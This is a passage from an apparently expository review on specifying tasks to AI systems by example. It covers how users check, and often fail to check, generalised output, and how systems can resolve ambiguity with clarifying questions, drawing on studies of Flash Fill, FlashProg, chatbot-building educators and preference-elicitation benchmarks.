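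Suppose the 80 wrong phone numbers are the ones with a country code. The top of the column comes from the same list of local customers as the example, and only 0.2% of the numbers there have a country code. A user who checks 20 of those numbers has a 96% chance of missing every error, and one who checks 149 still has a 74% chance. If the user instead looks for unusual rows, and one in five of the rows they pick has a country code, 14 checks are enough to bring that chance below 5%.

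People don't seem to look for unusual cases unprompted. For instance, the crowdworkers who trained image recognizers at home tested them on photos that were even less varied than the training photos.

### A column that looks right

John Walkenbach warned early on that Flash Fill users could overlook errors like these. Microsoft's training course for Excel 2013 shows how easily that could happen. The narrator glances at a preview of first names, says "They look good, so I press Enter", and moves on to the last names. In another column, the narrator accepts suggestions that are "not perfect" and then gives Flash Fill an extra example for names without a middle name, which works because the narrator has noticed the problem.

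Flash Fill leaves only fixed values in the cells, so the user can't inspect the rule that produced them. *Formula by Example*, an article from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), describes a newer Excel feature of the same name that writes a formula instead. The user can inspect the formula, and it updates when the data change. But if the formula is wrong, it will also be wrong for similar rows that the user adds later.

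Reading the rule is not easy either. Mayer and colleagues describe a Microsoft tool that extracts data from text files by example. Experienced users complained that they could not see how it worked, so Microsoft added an option that displays the program the tool has chosen. One of these experts responded, "If you can understand this, you're a better person than I am."

### What teachers tested and what students tried

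Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed record of how non-experts test what they build, in *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior*. They followed 87 educators who took an online course on AI and built 214 chatbots, such as tutors and guides to course rules. Over 18 months, the platform recorded 17,407 messages from the educators' tests, their colleagues and the chatbots' intended users.

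The educators set up each chatbot by writing a prompt in plain language. Only 31% of the prompts contained worked examples, and 50% contained guardrails, meaning rules about what the chatbot must not do. Most educators tested their chatbots, but usually briefly. They held a median of three test conversations each, and did all their testing within a single day for 61% of the chatbots they tested. They repeatedly tested and refined only 14% of the chatbots, tested 29% a few times, explored 39% casually, and did no real testing on the remaining 19%.

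In a study by Xiao and colleagues, 36 chatbots reached end users. The builders had already tried 91% of the kinds of routine request that these users made. End users also misused the chatbots by trying to get answers to their assignments, have the chatbot write their work for them, or persuade it to break its rules. Xiao and colleagues counted each kind of misuse once per chatbot and found 23 cases. The builders had tested only six of them (26%).

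Some of the tests the builders didn't run would have been useful. Giving direct answers accounted for 38% of the failures in end users' conversations but 4% of those in the builders' own. In 92% of these end-user failures, the prompt already told the chatbot not to do this. The builders had written the rule but hadn't tried to break it. Xiao and colleagues suggest that teachers naturally play the cooperative student they have in mind rather than one looking for a shortcut.

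Chatbots that were tested in more conversations before release did not fail less often afterward. This makes sense, since testing another routine request reveals little once routine requests work. But with only 36 chatbots, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit from testing, and some builders may have tested more because their chatbots were harder to get right.

The study shows which cases people think to check, but it is only indirect evidence about specification by example, because most of these educators wrote instructions without any examples. A gap in testing also doesn't show that a chatbot misgeneralized, since it may handle an untested request well. A chatbot that gives away answers despite a clear ban has failed to follow an instruction, which is different from picking the wrong rule from several that fit. These educators had just taken a course that covered how to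 evaluate AI output, so untrained users probably test less.

*Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues, 2023), an earlier laboratory study, examined how people without AI expertise design chatbot prompts. According to Xiao and colleagues' summary, such people judge a prompt from a single trial and expect what works with a person to work with the model. One success is weak evidence that a prompt works reliably. About 25% of the educators' chatbots' replies to end users departed from their prompts. If each reply independently had a 25% chance of failing, one trial would look fine 75% of the time, and five trials would all look fine 24% of the time.

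### What people say about checking

In surveys, many people say they check what AI gives them. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026). Seventy percent said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Of the 890 people who gave a relevant answer to a question about checking, 75% said they checked the results at least some of the time. One person who didn't check explained, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step."

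Other surveys report widely different rates of checking. In *Alignment Debt* (2025), 84.6% of users said they compared AI output with outside sources. But *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites one survey in which fewer than one in three users verified AI content, and another in which 66% of employees trusted it without checking. The differences probably reflect who answered and how the question was worded. For example, someone who looks up one answer in twenty can truthfully say they sometimes check. None of these figures measures how many errors the checks caught.

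These surveys also mostly concern factual answers, which people can look up. A quarter of those who described their checking to Kelley and colleagues compared the output with another source, often a search engine. A search engine can't confirm that an email is urgent to a particular person.

Even people who write code for a living often check AI-generated code informally. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, collected 527 accounts from researchers who had used AI for programming. Of these, 52.8% mentioned running the code, 3% mentioned automated tests and 2% mentioned review by another person. Running a program once shows that it works on one input, much as one good reply shows that a prompt works for one question. The researchers' confidence in their checking was more closely related to how much they trusted the tool and their own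 ability to do the task than to how they had checked, which was not reliably associated with confidence.

Confidence can also grow faster than skill. *Teaching Prompt-Based Programming with LLMs* (Tran, Marwan and Price, 2026) compared engineering students who took a 45-minute lesson in writing prompts for code with students who learned to read code instead. Test scores rose by 10.8 percentage points in the prompting group and 1.1 in the code-reading group, a difference that was not statistically significant. Confidence, which included confidence in judging whether the output was correct, rose by 35.4 points in the prompting group and 21.9 in the code-reading group, even though the code-reading group's scores had barely improved.

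### Helping users choose what to check

Spreadsheet researchers worked on this problem well before language models. In a method called "What You See Is What You Test", users mark the values they judge to be correct, and each cell's border shows how thoroughly they have tested it, so they can find gaps without knowing any testing theory. Studies found that people tested spreadsheets significantly more effectively this way than by checking whatever caught their eye.

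Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, in *Where Are My Intelligent Assistant's Mistakes?*, adapted the method to an assistant that sorts messages by topic. The software suggests which messages to check, using one of three methods:

- **Confidence** picks the messages whose topic the assistant is least sure about.
- **Similarity** picks "oddball" messages, the ones least like those the assistant learned from.
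- **Relevance** picks messages with few of the words that the assistant finds most useful for telling topics apart.

In tests without users, all three methods found more mistakes than random checks. The similarity method's success supports the argument against checking cases that resemble the examples. The confidence method found the most mistakes overall, but the other two were better at finding mistakes the assistant had made with high confidence. Uniform examples may often lead to such high-confidence mistakes. If every email the user marked as urgent was short, a system that learned to treat short emails as urgent may label a long email from the manager as not urgent with high confidence.

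When a user marks a message's predicted topic as right or wrong, the software marks similar messages with the same predicted topic the same way. With this help, users assessed an average of 117 predictions in ten minutes and found significantly more mistakes than without it. On a larger set, the same ten minutes of work was enough to assess 623 of 1,448 predictions.

These extra verdicts are less reliable than the user's own. The software treats two messages as similar if they score above 0.05 on a measure of shared words, where 1 means the same mix of words. With simple word counts, two messages of 15 different words each score about 0.07 if they share just one word. The software could therefore approve a message that differs from the one the user checked in the respect that matters.

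Only the user can check whether a system has generalized their personal preferences correctly. Groce, Kulesza and colleagues (2014) give the example of email filtering in *You Are the Only Possible Oracle*, and point out that users may be willing to judge fewer than ten cases.

The best methods that Groce and colleagues tested found at least three times as many errors as random checks. Even when a classifier was right 80% of the time, these methods could pick 5 to 25 cases of which 80% were errors. Errors are harder to find when a classifier is wrong on only 2% of cases. If the best methods still tripled the rate at which users found errors, from 2% to 6%, the chance of finding none in ten checks would fall from 82% to 54%. The user would still need about 49 checks to bring that chance below 5%.

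### Users who give up

Some users have the opposite problem and trust these systems too little to use them. Lau saw this with Sheepdog, a system that learned computer repairs by watching experts. System administrators could only find out what a learned procedure would do by running it, and they worried that one they sent to a client might wipe the client's hard disk. Lau argues that 99% accuracy is not enough if the remaining 1% can be destructive. The administrators' caution is reasonable, because a procedure with a 1% chance of wiping a disk each time it runs has a 63% chance of wiping at least one if it is run once for each of 100 clients.

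People also gave up because the systems took too much effort. Users of SMARTedit, a text editor that learned from demonstrations, felt they could make simple edits faster by hand. Some users of CoScripter, which recorded and replayed web tasks, complained that finding the right script took longer than doing the task themselves.

The time spent checking makes the system less worthwhile for short tasks. Suppose a user needs six seconds to fill in a row by hand and three seconds to check one. A column of 100 rows takes ten minutes to fill in by hand and five minutes to check in full, so the system saves at most five minutes, minus the time the user spent teaching it. A column of 4,000 rows takes almost seven hours to fill in by hand and more than three hours to check in full, but checking only 149 rows takes under eight minutes. The system therefore saves the most time on long columns, where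 users are least likely to check every row.

### How distrust and missed errors can coexist

Lau writes that when a CoScripter script went wrong halfway through a task, the software still reported success. Few users watched closely enough to notice such failures, although CoScripter displayed its scripts in plain English so that people could read and trust them.

The same person can abandon a useful system and rely on a faulty one, because trust depends on the errors they see. For example, a user may soon turn off an email filter that flags trivial messages but keep one that misses urgent ones, even though that could do far more harm, because the missed messages never appear in the flagged folder.

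People who distrust AI output check it more. In *Alignment Debt*, 91.5% of users who doubted the reliability of AI output cross-checked it, compared with 80.8% of the others. But people may still not check when they need to. In a survey by Kelley and colleagues, 11% of those who described their habits said they checked when something looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. The researchers warn that this could lead people to skip the check when the only errors are hard to spot.

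Catching obvious errors can even make the problem worse. Groce and colleagues cite spreadsheet researcher Raymond Panko's explanation for why so few people test their spreadsheets. Skipping tests saves time, and each error people happen to catch convinces them that they are good at catching errors. They don't see the errors they miss, so they have no reason to change their minds. More confidence is not always a bad sign, though. Mayer and colleagues set out to raise users' confidence by helping them remove errors.

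## Can a system settle the ambiguity by asking about examples?

A system can often find the rule a user wants by asking how it should treat a few well-chosen cases. The user then has to judge only those cases and doesn't need to come up with them. A handful of questions is usually enough if the system's candidate rules include the right one and the user answers correctly. If either condition fails, the system can assign high confidence to a wrong rule.

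### Seven rules, three questions

The procedure has four steps:

1. Keep every rule that fits the examples so far.
2. Find a case on which those rules disagree.
3. Ask the user about that case.
4. Discard the rules that the answer contradicts, and repeat until the remaining rules all agree.

In the urgent-email example, seven rules fit the three emails the user marked. The best question splits the rules as evenly as possible, so either answer eliminates many of them. The system therefore asks about emails with two of the three features, each of which splits the rules three to four. The table shows this process for a user who wants to flag emails from the manager that mention a deadline.

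| Is this email urgent? | User's answer | Rules that remain |
|---|---|---|
| From the manager, with a deadline, long | Yes | Manager; deadline; manager and deadline |
| From the manager, no deadline, short | No | Deadline; manager and deadline |
| From a colleague, with a deadline, short | No | Manager and deadline |

These three questions are enough to identify any of the seven rules. Each email lacks one feature, so the user says "no" only if the rule requires that feature. Two questions are not always enough, because two yes-or-no answers can be combined in only four ways. A user who cares only about the manager needs just two, since only the manager rule fits a "yes" to both of the first two emails. With ten features and 1,023 rules, ten questions are enough.

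A teacher who knew the manager rule could convey it with a single example. The system needs an extra question because it starts without the rule, but the user doesn't have to work out which email is informative.

### How to store 10³⁰ programs

When a system writes programs from a few examples, 10³⁰ candidates may fit, which is too many to list. Mayer and colleagues store them with version space algebra, which represents a set of programs by the alternatives for each part of the program.

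Suppose a user wants to extract "706" from 425-706-7709. The program needs a place to start and a place to end, and each has several possible descriptions:

| Where to start | Where to end |
|---|---|
| At the fifth character | At the seventh character |
| At the start of the second number | At the end of the second number |
| After the first hyphen | Before the last hyphen |

Any of the three starts works with any of the three ends, so six entries represent nine programs. This combination is called a join. If a program has ten parts with 1,000 alternatives each, 10,000 entries represent 1,000¹⁰ = 10³⁰ programs. The other basic operation, a union, puts two sets of alternatives together.

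The system can also process an answer without checking each program individually. If the user says that 0212-555-0147 should give "555", the system deletes "fifth character" and "seventh character", which eliminates five of the nine programs. *Interactive Program Synthesis* (2017) describes a way to search only the remaining programs after each answer, instead of starting again.

If each question halved the number of possible programs, cutting 10³⁰ programs down to one would take about 100 questions. The system can ask fewer because it only needs to separate programs that give different results on the user's data. In the study by Mayer and colleagues, it never needed more than five rounds of questions for any one type of data, such as authors' names.

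### The FlashProg study

That study tested FlashProg, a tool that extracts data from text files. The user highlights a few pieces of text as examples, and the tool highlights the rest. One of its two features for resolving ambiguity shows the chosen program in English and lets the user replace parts of it with alternatives.

FlashProg's other feature asks the user questions. The system swaps parts of its top-ranked program for the ten best alternatives, runs the resulting programs on the user's file and asks about the first place where their results differ. In a bibliography, for instance, it might ask whether to highlight "D. Richards", "C. D. Richards" or nothing. The answer becomes a new example.

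Twenty-nine people aged 19 to 34 completed the study, and all but one had programming experience. Each extracted data from three files: a list of bank addresses, a page of Amazon search results for "chair" and a log of biology experiments. They used the basic interface alone for one file, with English programs added for another, and with questions added for the third. Some values were easy to get wrong. A straightforward extraction from the log, for example, missed one of its five experiments. The researchers checked 31 such values and did not tell participants about their mistakes.

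| | Programs in English | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Errors, compared with the basic interface | Fewer (p = 0.06) | Fewer (p = 0.01) |
| Participants who used the feature | 13 of 29 (45%) | 27 of 29 (93%) |
| Average usefulness rating, from 1 to 7 | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| Confidence in the finished file | No significant difference | Higher (p = 0.07) |
| Trust in the program on new inputs | No significant difference | No significant difference |

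A p-value of 0.01 means that a difference at least this large would occur about once in 100 studies if the questions had no effect. The evidence that questions reduced errors is fairly strong, but the evidence for English programs falls just short of the usual threshold of 0.05. Errors did not differ significantly between the two features, and neither feature changed how long people took.

Mayer and colleagues had expected people to want to see the programs, because users of earlier tools had asked to. They suggest that people preferred the questions because the tool pointed out the ambiguity, whereas users of the program view had to find the mistake and work out how to fix it. Nine of the 13 people who opened the program view did not report using its lists of alternatives.

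It makes sense that the questions did not increase trust in the program on new inputs. They were only about the file the user had open, so an address format that first appears in next month's file could still cause errors.

More than 50 other people started the study but stopped before finishing the last task. The error results include the tasks they completed, but the ratings come only from the 29 people who finished, and they may have liked the tool more than most. Programming experience was not significantly related to the number of errors. That is encouraging for non-experts, but only one participant had no programming experience.

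### Cases the user's data do not contain

FlashProg can't ask about a country code if none of the user's phone numbers has one. A system can get around this by inventing a case. Jha, Gulwani and colleagues (2010), in *Oracle-Guided Component-Based Program Synthesis*, did this with a solver, which is software that finds values satisfying a set of logical conditions. Their system takes two programs, *P*₁ and *P*₂, that both fit the examples, and has the solver look for a distinguishing input, an *x* for which

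P₁(x) ≠ P₂(x)

If one program takes the second number and the other takes the second-to-last block, 1-212-555-0147 is a distinguishing input, because the first program returns "212" and the second returns "555". If no such input exists, the two programs always return the same result, so the system has nothing to ask.

Many kinds of programs are hard to translate into logical conditions. Zhang, Lowmanstone and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Program Synthesis by Augmented Examples*, used another method for regular expressions. Their tool converts each candidate expression into a network of states that a string passes through one character at a time. It then looks for a string that one candidate accepts and another rejects. Suppose a user wants phone numbers with an optional plus sign. If one candidate allows at most one plus sign and another allows any number, the string "++91" distinguishes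 them. The tool can also show corner cases for a single candidate, such as an empty string or a plus sign on its own.

Users can also annotate their own examples. For instance, they can mark the plus sign in "+91" as literal and the digits as standing for any digits. This tells the tool how to generalize, which would otherwise depend on its inductive bias.

Twelve computer science students solved one task with these features and another without them. Without the features, they had to write their own counterexamples or mark parts of the suggested expressions as right or wrong.

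| | With augmented examples | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who succeeded within 15 minutes | 12 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Average number of rounds | 3.3 | 7.7 |
| Average time | 7.3 minutes | 12.5 minutes |

The difference is larger than the 12.5-minute figure implies, because the researchers stopped people after 15 minutes. Seven of the 12 participants used strings the tool had generated as counterexamples. The study does not show how much of the improvement came from those strings rather than from marking characters. All the participants had programmed for at least two years, so the results suggest that even trained people have trouble thinking of revealing cases. Zhang and colleagues found a similar gap in 122 requests for regular expressions on Stack Overflow, a question site for programmers. All the requests included examples, but the examples alone were enough to solve only 18.

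### Models that recognize an informative case

An image classifier has no list of rules to compare, but it can still choose which items to ask about. A common version of this method, called active learning, picks the item whose most likely label has the lowest probability. In an example from Tamkin and colleagues (2022), the labeled items are red squares and blue circles. A blue square is then ambiguous because its color matches one group and its shape matches the other, so a good active learner should ask for its label.

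Tamkin and colleagues tested this on photos of birds. In the training photos, 95% of landbirds had land behind them and 95% of waterbirds had water, so a classifier could learn to recognize the background instead of the bird. Only the 5% of photos with mismatched backgrounds distinguish the two rules, and a random selection of 100 photos would contain about five of them.

A model pretrained on a large collection of other images chose mismatched photos far more often than chance. It reached random selection's final accuracy with a fifth as many labels. On three other datasets, random selection needed 1.3 to 1.8 times as many labels as the model did. Models without pretraining did no better, or did worse, when they chose their own photos. This may be because the pretrained models already represented bird and background as separate features, so a mismatch made them uncertain.

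Language models can now write the examples that reveal an ambiguity. *Intent Formalization* (2026) describes TiCoder, which has a model write several versions of a program and then looks for tests that give different results across versions. If a user asks for the elements that two lists share, TiCoder might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. The user can answer "yes", "no" or "undefined". If the answer is "no", TiCoder eliminates the versions that keep duplicates.

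### When the model is too sure to ask

Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, calculate how many questions such a system needs. In their method, a language model writes candidate programs in Python, and its probabilities determine how plausible each one is. The system groups programs that give the same results on a sample of inputs. It asks about the input whose answer should reduce its uncertainty the most, and stops when one group has a probability above 50%.

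Suppose the right group starts with a probability *p* of at most ½, and every answer provides at least γ bits of information. An answer provides at least one bit if no answer had a probability above 50% beforehand. The system then stops after at most

⌊(1/γ) × log₂(1/(2p))⌋ + 1

questions, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With γ = 1, a right answer that the model considers 1% likely takes at most six questions, and one it considers 0.1% likely takes at most nine. Unusual intentions therefore need only a few more questions in theory.

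The formula limits how long the system asks, but doesn't guarantee that the system finds the right program. If a wrong group starts with a higher probability than the right one and fits every answer, the system returns the wrong group. In all six models Chan and Cotterell tested, the most probable group was right far less often than its probability implied. This overconfidence often made the system stop too early.

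Even a well-calibrated model can stop asking questions too early for a minority, such as the 10% of users who care about the manager when the other 90% care about deadlines. A system that stops once it is 50% confident in a rule accepts the deadline rule without asking anything, although one question would have identified the minority. Raising the threshold to 95% would help those users, but everyone else would have to answer a question too.

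In tests on 1,114 hidden Python functions, five of the six language models were more accurate with the method than when they chose their own questions, and the sixth was less accurate. The largest improvement was from 11% to 33%, and the best score was 42%. All six models were small by current standards, so these scores are weak evidence of how the strongest models would do. The answers to the questions came from the hidden function, so they were always correct.

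### Questions people can answer

The most informative example for a system can be hard for a person to judge. In *Choose, Don't Label*, Barnaby, Ding and colleagues (2026) describe a user, Alice, who wants to blur every face in her photos except her own. Her first example also fits a rule that leaves smiling people unblurred and one that leaves blonde people unblurred. A crowded photo might distinguish these rules well, but Alice would have to check every face in it.

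The tool Socrates asks a multiple-choice question about an imaginary photo. In it, Alice is blonde and smiling, person X is smiling but not blonde, and person Y is blonde but not smiling. If Alice answers that only her own face should be left clear, she rules out both the rule that leaves smiling faces clear and the rule that leaves blonde faces clear. Socrates works out the scene and the answer options by logically analyzing the candidate programs, and a language model puts them into words.

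Eighteen computer science students answered both kinds of question. The table shows how often they were right.

| Task | Multiple choice | Giving the output for a case |
|---|---|---|
| Rearranging tables | 93.8% | 86.7% |
| Rearranging nested data | 77.8% | 54.1% |
| Editing images | 88.2% | 57.9% |
| Searching for images | 92.3% | 57.8% |
| All tasks | 88.5% | 64.1% |

With images, people often misidentified or overlooked something. Small error rates add up because the system relies on every answer. If errors were independent, a person would answer all four of four questions correctly 61% of the time with multiple choice and 17% of the time when giving outputs. Socrates needed four to six questions on average, so people would often make at least one mistake even with multiple choice.

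With simulated users who never made mistakes, Socrates found the intended program in all 157 test tasks. Methods that could ask only about a fixed set of inputs ended with a wrong program in about 15% of the image tasks and nearly a quarter of the other tasks. In most of these failures, the remaining candidate programs agreed on every input in the set but differed on inputs outside it. However, Barnaby and colleagues always included the intended program among the candidates, so they did not test what happens when it is missing.

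The system can also misread the example it asks about. If face recognition misses Alice in a photo, the user's correct answer seems to contradict the right program. The method in *Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (2025) therefore keeps any program that fits the answer under at least one plausible reading of the image. It can also ask the user what the image shows.

### Why the answers don't reveal a missing rule

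Suppose the user in the email example cares about emails sent before 9 a.m., and the three marked emails all arrived early. The system considers only sender, deadline and length. It asks its three questions about emails that arrived in the afternoon, and the user says "no" each time. The only rule left requires all three features, so the system treats the ambiguity as settled. Although the user answered honestly, the system will miss any early email that lacks one of those features.

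More questions of this kind could not have revealed the problem. The system asks only about cases on which the remaining rules disagree, so whether the user answers "yes" or "no", at least one rule remains. For the same reason, a mistaken answer can eliminate the right rule without causing a contradiction.

The system could catch some of these errors by also asking about a few cases on which the remaining rules agree. If the user disagrees with all the rules on such a case, either the right rule was never on the list or an earlier answer was wrong. FlashProg partly allows for this by letting users reject both suggestions or add their own example.

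### Filling a gap or showing it

A system that doesn't ask has to fill in whatever the user left unspecified. *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026) reviews 198 interactive AI systems, mostly for creative work such as writing, design and coding, and describes two ways of handling what a user leaves open.

With "default and edit", the system picks a value and assumes it is acceptable unless the user changes it. For example, when someone asks the audio tool Sonora to add a sound to a scene, Sonora chooses the volume and position. With "structural decomposition", the system shows the user what was left open. The animation tool Narrative Motion Blocks turns the unspecified quantities in a request into sliders, which have default values but let the user see that there was something to choose. An email filter could likewise display "from the manager", "mentions a deadline"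 and "short" as three conditions it is unsure about.

The better approach depends on why the detail is open. Ram and colleagues distinguish three kinds of gap, and a silent default affects each differently.

| Kind of gap | What the user wants | Effect of a silent default |
|---|---|---|
| Underconstrained | Any reasonable choice | Saves a pointless question |
| Underexpressed | A specific answer the user hasn't conveyed | Is wrong unless it happens to match |
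| Indeterminate | Nothing definite until the user sees the options | Makes the decision for the user |

Questions about examples work best for an underexpressed gap, because the user already has an answer. Even then, Ram and colleagues point out that a fixed set of options works only if it includes that answer.

When a user has no settled preference, the question helps create one, and different options could have led to a different preference. The user with the manager's long document, due in four months, can answer "yes" or "no" without having had a view before. Almost none of the 198 systems distinguish tentative preferences from firm ones, so a system like these would treat a guess made on the spot as a settled rule.

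## Can questions in words bring out missing preferences?

Questions in words can bring out preferences that users have but forget to mention, and most people find answering them no harder than writing a description. These questions often fail when the user has no preference yet. The user may then need to see examples or hear an explanation first, which can also influence what they want.

A question in words can cover more cases than a question about a distinguishing example. "Do you enjoy reading about health?" covers a whole category of articles, whereas a system that can only show examples has to ask about articles one at a time.

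### Five minutes of questions

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 questioned people for five minutes and then predicted their decisions. Each of the 388 participants worked on one of three tasks: saying which online articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which strings of text look like email addresses.

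Some participants answered open questions from GPT-4, some answered its yes-or-no questions, and some judged edge cases it generated, such as a starving thief who takes bread that would otherwise go to waste. Others wrote a paragraph about their preferences. In the article task, two more groups labelled real articles, one group with articles the system picked at random and the other with articles it picked for variety. Between 19 and 31 people used each method in each task.

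Participants then gave yes-or-no answers to new cases, and GPT-4 estimated how likely they were to say yes to each. The measure, p(correct), is the probability GPT-4 gave to the person's actual answer. If GPT-4 put "yes" at 80%, p(correct) is 0.8 for someone who said yes and 0.2 for someone who said no. For each minute of interaction, Li and colleagues calculated how much higher the average p(correct) was than when GPT-4 had no information about the person. The score is the area under the resulting curve.

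The area is larger when a method achieves the same gain sooner. If one method raises p(correct) by 0.10 in the first minute and adds nothing afterwards, while another raises it steadily by 0.10 over five minutes, their areas are 0.45 and 0.25.

| Task | Compared with no information | Compared with other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | All three kinds of question helped | Open questions did significantly better than labelling |
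| Stealing bread | All three kinds of question helped | Yes-or-no questions did better than written descriptions, but not significantly |
| Email addresses | Only invented edge cases helped significantly | Yes-or-no questions did better than written descriptions, which did slightly worse than no information |

Participants rated the questions as no more mentally demanding than writing a description, and often less so. Yes-or-no questions and edge cases were the easiest. The questions also raised points people had not considered, especially in the bread and email tasks. Users of BYOC, the email sorter that interviewed them, had said much the same.

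The results for email addresses are weaker evidence about non-experts, because Li and colleagues recruited some of those participants from computer science programmes. GPT-4's scores are also out of date. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tested eight later models on customer service requests from simulated users who gave details only when asked. On telecom problems, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions on average and scored 5.5 points higher than it did without asking, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 questions and gained 31.9 points.

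### What a description leaves out

Questions help partly because people overestimate how completely they have described their preferences. Li and colleagues asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how well their paragraph covered their preferences. In the article task, the average fell from 5.3 before people saw the test cases to 3.9 afterwards. One person wrote that "an email address should finish with .com or co.uk" and then accepted user@domain.edu.

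Choices can reveal more than a description. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) found that as few as two choices predicted people's other choices as well as a prompt they had written. Participants misjudged the two methods and often picked the less accurate one. Written prompts did better than labels in the comparison of comment filters, so the better method probably depends on whether the preference is easy to put into words.

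A question also covers only what the questioner thinks to ask about. Chen (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed data from 1,396 people who said how much seven qualities of AI answers mattered to them and then rated 29,347 answers. Features the survey didn't mention, such as length and formatting, were at least as closely related to the ratings as text-based measures of the seven qualities. People's own remarks were more useful, as those who had asked for shorter answers gave less weight to length when they rated later answers. An assistant that asks "How important is clarity to you?" may therefore learn less than one that asks what was wrong with its last answer.

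### When there is no answer to give

All of this assumes that the user has a preference to report. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks for a personal essay about a hard lesson and finds the first draft too neutral. The assistant asks what tone they want, and they don't know. The next draft is too emotional, and the one after that is too distant. The user realizes only after seeing these drafts that they want an essay that is restrained but still revealing. This preference did not exist when the assistant asked, unlike one that a user has but forgot or neglected to show.

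Kim and colleagues represent such preferences as a tree that runs from general to specific. A user may know that a poem should include an animal, later realize that it should be a pet, and then decide on a cat. At each point, the user can state only what they have already worked out. A user who has only got as far as "a pet" can't usefully answer "What kind of pet?", but can recognize that they want a cat when they see one in a draft or are asked "How about a cat?"

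They trained two small language models on simulated users of this kind, rewarding the models for each preference the user discovered. The trained models learned to offer contrasting options when a request was vague and to refine one option once it became clearer. In a study with 75 people, 84% of those who wrote with a trained model rated the conversation at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the untrained model and 72% for the untrained model with instructions to help users explore. If the three groups were equal in size, those percentages represent 21, 20 and 18 people out of 25, so the groups differed little on this measure.

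Asking questions is sometimes a better way to start than showing options. *When and How to Ask* (2026), a study of recommendation systems, found that people preferred questions about attributes while their needs were vague, and preferred to react to specific items once their needs were clearer. That order makes sense for shopping, because people can usually name a price before they know which product they want.

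### Stated, recognized or explained

A user may be able to state one preference immediately but need help with another. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) therefore sorts features into three types by what the user needs in order to form a preference about them. The names of the types come from the economics of information.

| Kind of feature | What the user needs | Example |
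|---|---|---|
| Search | A question | The price of a pair of boots |
| Experience | Examples to react to | Whether a film builds tension slowly |
| Credence | An explanation | Whether a fabric is viscose or lyocell |

In this model, the user starts with preferences about only a few features. The assistant's messages can add others, but the kind of help a message provides determines which features it can add. A question adds search features, an example can add search and experience features, and an explanation can add search and credence features.

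Suppose an assistant is helping a new hiker choose boots and asks what lug depth they prefer. The hiker has never heard of lugs, so they can't answer. If the assistant explains that lugs are the ridges on the sole and that their depth affects which terrain is safe, the hiker can choose a depth based on where they plan to walk. Without that explanation, the hiker may not recognize the right boots even when the assistant recommends them.

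Saracay and colleagues tested the idea with 25 people who imagined buying a sweater. For each of ten features, participants could answer a question directly or ask for examples or an explanation. Everyone asked for help at least once, with 11 people (44%) asking for both kinds and 14 for only one. People stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples they had requested, and in 75% after an explanation.

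Apart from gender, no feature belonged to the same kind for everyone, so a developer can't just prepare a list of features that need explaining. The 85% and 75% are harder to interpret because Saracay and colleagues counted any written answer as a preference, even one made up on the spot. The study also had no group that only heard the question again, so some people might have answered on the second attempt without help.

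### A shopping test

Saracay and colleagues then built a benchmark to test whether language models give users the right kind of help. It has 100 simulated shoppers each for clothes, films and books. Each shopper is based on a real person's history, and the target is an item that person bought or rated highly. The assistant talks to the shopper for up to five turns, searches the catalogue and recommends five items. The shopper then picks one, using only the preferences they have formed by that point. The attempt succeeds if they pick the target.

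Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 94.3% of the time when it received the shopper's full preferences at the start, but only 27.6% of the time when it had to draw them out in conversation. The table shows the results of these conversations for all five models.

| Model | Clothes | Films | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33% | 15% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 35% | 11% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 42% | 46% | 20% |
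| GPT-5.2 | 56% | 21% | 6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26% | 23% | 8% |

Preferences that the shoppers had yet to form explain only part of the drop. GPT-5.2 averaged 57.0% even with shoppers who could answer any question, and 27.7% with shoppers who also needed examples and explanations.

The models' instructions summarized the three kinds of feature, yet none of the models explained technical features. They showed examples but often described only the features the shopper had already mentioned. When the researchers replaced these descriptions with complete ones from the catalogue, GPT-4.1 mini's average rose from 36% to 46%. Even without this help, GPT-4.1 mini had the best average of the five models, probably because it tended to use all five turns. GPT-5.2 ended 37% of its conversations after two turns, and it used a fifth of its questions to have shoppers confirm something they had already said.

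The simulated shoppers are in some ways less capable than real ones. Because the benchmark infers each feature's kind from purchase histories, no simulated clothes shopper can say whether they want something waterproof until they have seen examples, or something vegan until they have heard an explanation. Many real people could answer both questions immediately. A real shopper might also be happy with a sweater very similar to the target, which the benchmark counts as a failure. In other ways the simulated shoppers are easier to help, since a single suitable example always works and they never change their minds. The drop in score between the two kinds of shopper is therefore more informative than any single score.

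### Learning which questions to ask

With only a few turns available, an assistant has to choose its questions well. The standard way to compare them is by their value of information, which Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define as

V(a | h) = E[max_y E(U(y) | h, a, o)] − max_y E(U(y) | h)

Here *h* is the conversation so far, *a* is the question, *o* is the user's answer, *y* is what the assistant produces and *U*(*y*) is how much the user values it. The first term is the highest expected value the assistant can achieve after hearing the answer, averaged over the possible answers. The second term is the highest expected value it can achieve without asking.

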